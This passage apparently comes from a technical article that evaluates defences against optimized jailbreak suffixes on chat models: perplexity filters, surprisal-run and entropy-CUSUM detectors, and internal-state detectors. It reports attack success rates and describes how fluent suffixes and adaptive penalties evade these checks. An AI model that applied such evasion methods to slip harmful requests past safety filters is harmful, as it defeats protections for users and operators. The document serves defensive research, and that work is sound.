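The other limit is that the proof needs a true distance, in which going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that this fails for adversarial patches, which are small areas such as stickers that an attacker adds to an image, if we measure a patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. A universal trigger is similar, because it adds a block of text and leaves the rest unchanged. Counting inserted, deleted and replaced words does give a true distance, but it puts "the film was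 good" and "the film was bad" only one step apart, so a detector that has to accept both with their correct labels can't be robust at a distance of one.

A simpler version of the argument avoids both limits for triggers at the front of an input. Suppose a detector labels every original input correctly and, when an attacker adds up to three tokens to the front, either rejects the input or labels it correctly. A defender can delete tokens from the front, one at a time, until the detector accepts the remaining text. The detector will accept by the time the whole trigger is gone. If it accepts earlier, its label is still correct, because the remaining text is the original input with a shorter trigger. This takes at most four runs of the detector. A perfect detector for short triggers would therefore also give us a practical classifier that no short trigger can fool, so we should be as sceptical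 of such a detector as we would be of such a classifier.

This version holds only if the trigger leaves the right answer unchanged, which isn't true of every fluent phrase. Neither version shows that perplexity filters are bad at recognizing gibberish, because a filter can recognize gibberish perfectly and still let every fluent attack through. Zhu and colleagues note that a perplexity filter checks whether a prompt is readable and doesn't try to detect attacks as such.

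### What the filter still costs an attacker

Even so, a defender can keep the filter, because many attackers won't adapt to it. The filter stops gibberish suffixes copied from the internet, as GCG's zero success rates against it show.

Jain and colleagues estimate that existing attacks on chat models take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. They argue that a defense that multiplies this computation is therefore valuable even if it can be beaten. A filter can have this effect. In the bigram experiment, getting past a neural filter took about 4.5 times as much computation as getting past a bigram filter.

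But the extra computation needed depends on the search method. Zhu and colleagues gave AutoDAN the same number of optimization steps as GCG and the same number of candidates per step, so producing text that passed the filter didn't require a larger search. Much of the effort of evading the filter went into inventing the method, which later attackers can reuse.

Without a filter, GCG succeeded 96.4% of the time on Vicuna and AutoDAN 88.0%, so an attacker who switched to AutoDAN because of the filter would lose only about eight percentage points. In other settings, AutoDAN's fluent suffixes worked better than GCG's even without a filter. For example, when the search used only one harmful request instead of 25, AutoDAN's suffixes worked on 77.6% of new requests and GCG's on 44.0%.

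Defenders may also benefit from secrecy. Jain and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows everything about a defense, since companies can keep both the chat model and the filter private. Secrecy would help against an attack that barely passes a known threshold. It would help much less against a suffix that is more predictable than most ordinary prompts, because the attacker wouldn't need to know the threshold.

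In 2023, AutoDAN's suffixes also worked on chat models whose weights weren't public. Zhu and colleagues generated the suffixes using Vicuna-7B and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which had its own filters for harmful requests and replies. The figures below are from tests without a perplexity filter.

| Result | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Azure's filter for harmful requests | 90.0% | 79.4% |
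| Full success on GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 58.9% |
| Full success on GPT-4 | 0.0% | 28.9% |

GCG suffixes usually transfer better when the search uses several models, so searching with only one puts GCG at a disadvantage. Still, the fluent suffixes worked far more often than GCG's, and the attacker had no access to the internals of either target.

In the first row, Azure's filter for harmful requests stopped about one in five prompts with fluent suffixes, compared with one in ten with gibberish suffixes. A perplexity filter that forces attackers to write readable text may therefore make their prompts somewhat easier for other filters to recognize, though most of the fluent prompts in this test still got through.

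## Can other language-model statistics catch fluent triggers?

AutoDAN's suffixes pass a perplexity filter because their average surprisal is low. But the average doesn't show whether the surprising tokens are next to each other, whether the model's next-token entropy was high where they occurred, or whether that entropy rose partway through the text and stayed high. Any of these patterns might reveal a trigger that a perplexity filter misses.

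### Runs of surprising tokens

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, look for an unbroken stretch of improbable tokens. Their detector labels each token as ordinary ($c_i=0$) or part of an attack ($c_i=1$). It assumes that ordinary tokens follow the language model's probabilities, while attack tokens are random picks from $V$ printable tokens and so have a surprisal of $\ln V$ each. It then chooses the labels that minimize

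$$\sum_{i}\big[(1-c_i)\,s(w_i)+c_i\,(\ln V+\mu)\big]+\lambda\sum_{i}|c_{i+1}-c_i|.$$

The last sum counts the places where the label switches, and each switch adds a penalty of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, the detector labels every token separately and would flag a lone rare surname. At a very high $\lambda$, all tokens get the same label, which amounts to filtering on the perplexity of the whole input. In between, the detector flags a stretch only if its surprisal is high enough to outweigh the switching penalties. The setting $\mu$ raises or lowers the penalty for using the attack label.

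By default, $\lambda$ is 20 and $\mu$ is −1. With 50,000 printable tokens, the attack label carries a penalty of about 9.8 per token. If a prompt ends with a 20-token suffix whose average surprisal is 12, labeling the suffix as an attack lowers the total penalty by 44 and adds 20 for one switch between labels, so the detector flags it. Labeling a single mid-prompt token with a surprisal of 15 as an attack would lower the penalty by only 5 and add 40 for two switches, so the token passes.

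Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests, using the smallest version of GPT-2. The detector classified all of them correctly. It also flagged 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix. The researchers don't say whether each suffix was universal or made for one request. The plain requests came from the same source as the attacked ones, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on code or other languages.

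The detector can't catch fluent triggers at these settings. It never flags a stretch with an average surprisal below 9.8 (a perplexity of about 18,000), and AutoDAN's suffixes on Vicuna had a perplexity of 12. Lowering $\mu$ far enough to flag them would also flag most ordinary text. The detector also misses short gibberish. With the invented probabilities from the first section, flagging "zoning tapping fiennes" would reduce the objective by about 3, far less than the penalty for a switch. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes attacks are long runs of improbable tokens.

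### Surprisal relative to entropy

Almost any surname is improbable after "directed by", but a surname of some kind is exactly what we'd expect there. One way to allow for this is to subtract the entropy from the surprisal and divide by the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

$$d_i=\frac{s(w_i)-H_i}{\ln V}.$$

Here are three invented cases, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Token | Surprisal | Entropy | Difference | Divided by 10.8 |
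|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname after "directed by" | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Gibberish after "in spite" | 11.5 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 1.05 |
| Plausible word in a fluent trigger | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The surname and the gibberish both have high surprisal, but only the gibberish has a large difference. In an informal test with GPT-2, ordinary text had values near zero, while tokens in GCG suffixes often had values between 0.5 and 1. That test didn't measure detection rates or false positive rates, so the idea is still exploratory.

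The measure might reduce false alarms, but it is unlikely to catch fluent triggers. Entropy is the expected surprisal, so in text sampled from the language model, surprisal minus entropy averages about zero. A search that rewards predictable tokens pushes that average lower. Entropy also can't be negative, so the average difference can't exceed the average surprisal. For a suffix with a perplexity of 12, that limit is 2.5, or 0.23 after dividing.

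### A sustained rise in entropy

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses entropy without surprisal. The paper reports that entropy often rises when an optimized suffix begins and then stays higher, even if the suffix is fluent. The rise at any one token may be unremarkable, so the detector adds up the rises across tokens. Plausibly, an attacker has more readable words to choose from where entropy is high, so the search would tend to favor those places.

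The detector first needs to know what entropy is normal. It gets this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. If $H^{\text{sys}}_i$ are the entropies at the tokens of the system prompt, the baseline and the typical spread around it are

$$\hat\mu=\text{median}(H^{\text{sys}}_i),\qquad \hat\sigma=1.4826\cdot\text{median}\big(|H^{\text{sys}}_i-\hat\mu|\big).$$

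The factor 1.4826 makes $\hat\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful here because a few extreme values barely affect them. The detector then standardizes the entropy at each token of the user's message and updates a running sum $W_t$, which starts at zero:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},\qquad W_t=\max\big(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k\big).$$

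The method raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$ is subtracted at every token to stop small rises from adding up, and it is zero in the main experiments. The method is a version of CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a 1954 test for detecting a shift in the average of a series of measurements.

Suppose the system prompt gives $\hat\mu=2$ and $\hat\sigma=1$, and the threshold is 4. A six-token message might then look like this:

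| Token | Entropy | Standardized entropy | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | **4.2** |

The low entropy at token 3 cancels the isolated rise at token 2. Entropy is moderately high at tokens 4 to 6, and together they take the sum past the threshold. The detector estimates that the suffix began at token 4, just after the last reset. With a slack of 0.5, the sum would have reached only 2.7, too low to raise an alarm.

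Because the sum can't go below zero, predictable text at the start of a message doesn't offset a later rise. So the padding that Kim and colleagues used to lower a prompt's average perplexity should not work here, at least if it comes before the suffix.

Real thresholds are much higher than 4. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give 43.9 as a representative value for Llama-2-7B. To reach it from zero, a 20-token suffix would need an average standardized entropy of 2.2. A three-token trigger would almost certainly fall short, because entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. With the baseline in the example, three tokens could add at most 25.

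Long harmless messages, such as a pasted document, can set off false alarms. If their entropies average out to the baseline, the sum rises and falls at random but can't go below zero, so it eventually reaches any threshold. With independent steps and a standard deviation of 1, this would take about 43.9², or 1,900, tokens on average. More slack would prevent this, but the detector would also miss more attacks.

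### Results on existing attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. Every attack was a harmful request followed by an optimized suffix. The suffixes came from five families:

- GCG, with 200 suffixes
- AutoDAN, with 200
- AdvPrompter, with 312, which trains a small language model to write suffixes
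- BEAST, with 100, which uses beam search
- AutoDAN-HGA, with 200, which recombines candidate prompts with a genetic algorithm and is a different attack from AutoDAN

The results don't separate universal suffixes from those made for a single request.

The results use two scores, AUROC and F1. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, unlike F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

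| Detector on Llama-2-7B | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-input perplexity | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Highest surprisal of any token | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Best windowed perplexity (15 tokens) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Running sum of entropy | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Running sum of surprisal | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Whole-input perplexity fails this test partly because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. This is a reasonable way to find out whether another statistic adds anything, but it doesn't show how badly perplexity would do on a service's real traffic.

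The last row shows that a running sum works better on surprisal than on entropy, which is surprising given the detector's design. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding up small deviations, not from the switch to entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say this too, but they keep entropy because they consider the system prompt a usable baseline for it and not for surprisal. On this model, at least, the fluent suffixes seem to affect ordinary surprisal in a way that windowed filters use poorly.

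At the threshold with the best F1, 79.6% of the prompts that set off the entropy detector were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and the rest were harmless. Together with the F1 score, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. The same calculation for the 15-token windowed filter gives 83% and 42%. The running sum therefore raised roughly half as many false alarms as the windowed filter, at about the same catch rate.

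The comparison of where alarms occur is less fair to windowed filters. Only 17% to 46% of their alarms count as inside the suffix, but this excludes windows that straddle its beginning. Including those raises the 15-token filter's share from 39% to 66%. The entropy detector never raised an alarm before the suffix, but it could hardly have done so on a short request, because 15 tokens would need an average standardized entropy of about 3 to reach the threshold.

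The benchmark also lacks an important control, in which ordinary text of the same length as the suffixes is added to the same requests. Its harmless prompts are questions and instructions with nothing added, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched them to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. The highest value of a running sum tends to grow with the length of the text, so if the attacked prompts were longer, that alone would raise their scores. The control would show how much of the rise in entropy comes from optimization.

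On the other five models, the entropy detector's F1 was between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filter. The entropy detector was clearly ahead on Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0.03 ahead on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Vicuna-7B, the two were level on F1, and the entropy detector had a lower AUROC (0.82 against 0.85). With a slack of 0.5, it fell behind the windowed filter on both Vicuna models.

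### Individual families, unseen attacks and false alarms

Alshaalan and Rodrigues show results for individual attack families mostly as curves. GCG suffixes make the running sum rise abruptly, while fluent suffixes raise it more gradually and less consistently. The overall catch rate still sets a lower limit for the four fluent families combined. If the detector caught 84% of all attacks on Llama-2-7B, it must have caught at least about 80% of the fluent ones, even if it caught every GCG suffix. But the rate for one of the four families could be much lower.

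A defender will also face attacks that didn't exist when they chose the threshold. To imitate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using four attack families and tested on the fifth. Averaged over all families and models, F1 was 0.47 for the entropy detector and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. Much of the fall from 0.82 comes from having fewer attacks in each test. A detector that catches 84% of 200 attacks and flags 22% of 1,012 harmless prompts has an F1 of only 0.57. The entropy detector lost its lead on new attacks, though the comparison favours the windowed filter because the filter uses whichever window length did best in each test.

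The false positive rate is the bigger obstacle to using the detector alone. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, a rate of 22% would mean about 220,000 false alarms. In a separate test on 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, the detector similarly caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also examined a threshold that flags 10% of harmless prompts, but they report only where the false alarms occurred, not how many attacks it caught. Except in plotted curves, they give no detection rate at a false positive rate near the 0.5% that Mura and colleagues used for a windowed filter.

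The detector does work better than the best windowed filter on unusual harmless text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the harmless prompts with ones that had about three times the perplexity, then chose new thresholds. The detector's average F1 over the six models stayed at about 0.82, while the filter's fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

False alarms do less harm if they only lead to another check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text. Of the 17,297 test prompts, 4.2% were attacks. At one threshold, 42% of prompts skipped the first version of Llama Guard, compared with 18% with a windowed filter. F1 stayed about the same as when Llama Guard checked everything, but the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%. Each skipped check saves about half a second of computation. The detector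 adds very little computation because it reuses probabilities that the chat model already computes.

### The missing adaptive test

None of the 1,012 attacks was designed to evade the entropy detector. Some of the GCG suffixes were adaptive, but they were optimized to evade Llama Guard, which uses a different signal. AutoDAN and the other fluent attacks are designed to keep text predictable, and any effect on the detector's running sum is incidental. The experiments therefore show that the detector catches many existing attacks, but they don't test it against an attacker who knows about it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may look for suffixes that keep the shift in entropy small.

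Such an attacker could penalize high entropy during the search, just as earlier attackers penalized high perplexity. With white-box access, they can compute the entropy and its gradient from the same probabilities. They also don't need to keep every token below the baseline, because the running sum falls whenever entropy is low.

The penalty would probably make the attack somewhat harder, because lower entropy means fewer plausible words to choose from. If entropy averages $H$ per token, a language model has very roughly $e^{nH}$ typical continuations of $n$ tokens. For 20 tokens, lowering the average entropy from 3 to 2 cuts the number from about 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10¹⁷. That is still far more sequences than any search could test, but we can't infer from the count how many of them work as attacks.

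This test matters because detectors can fail against attacks designed to evade them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attacked detectors that read a chat model's internal signals, adding a term to GCG's objective to evade each one. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares the model's internal state with a pattern associated with refusals. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it missed nearly all the adaptive attacks. On Llama-2-7B, 78% of the attacks both worked and escaped detection, as did 90% on Vicuna-7B.

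The same paper proposes a detector that tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer. It still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna-7B, so knowing about a detector doesn't always let an attacker evade it. But the same researchers designed the detector and the attacks, and a better search might evade it, just as AutoDAN evaded perplexity filters after the attacks in Jain and colleagues' early test had failed.
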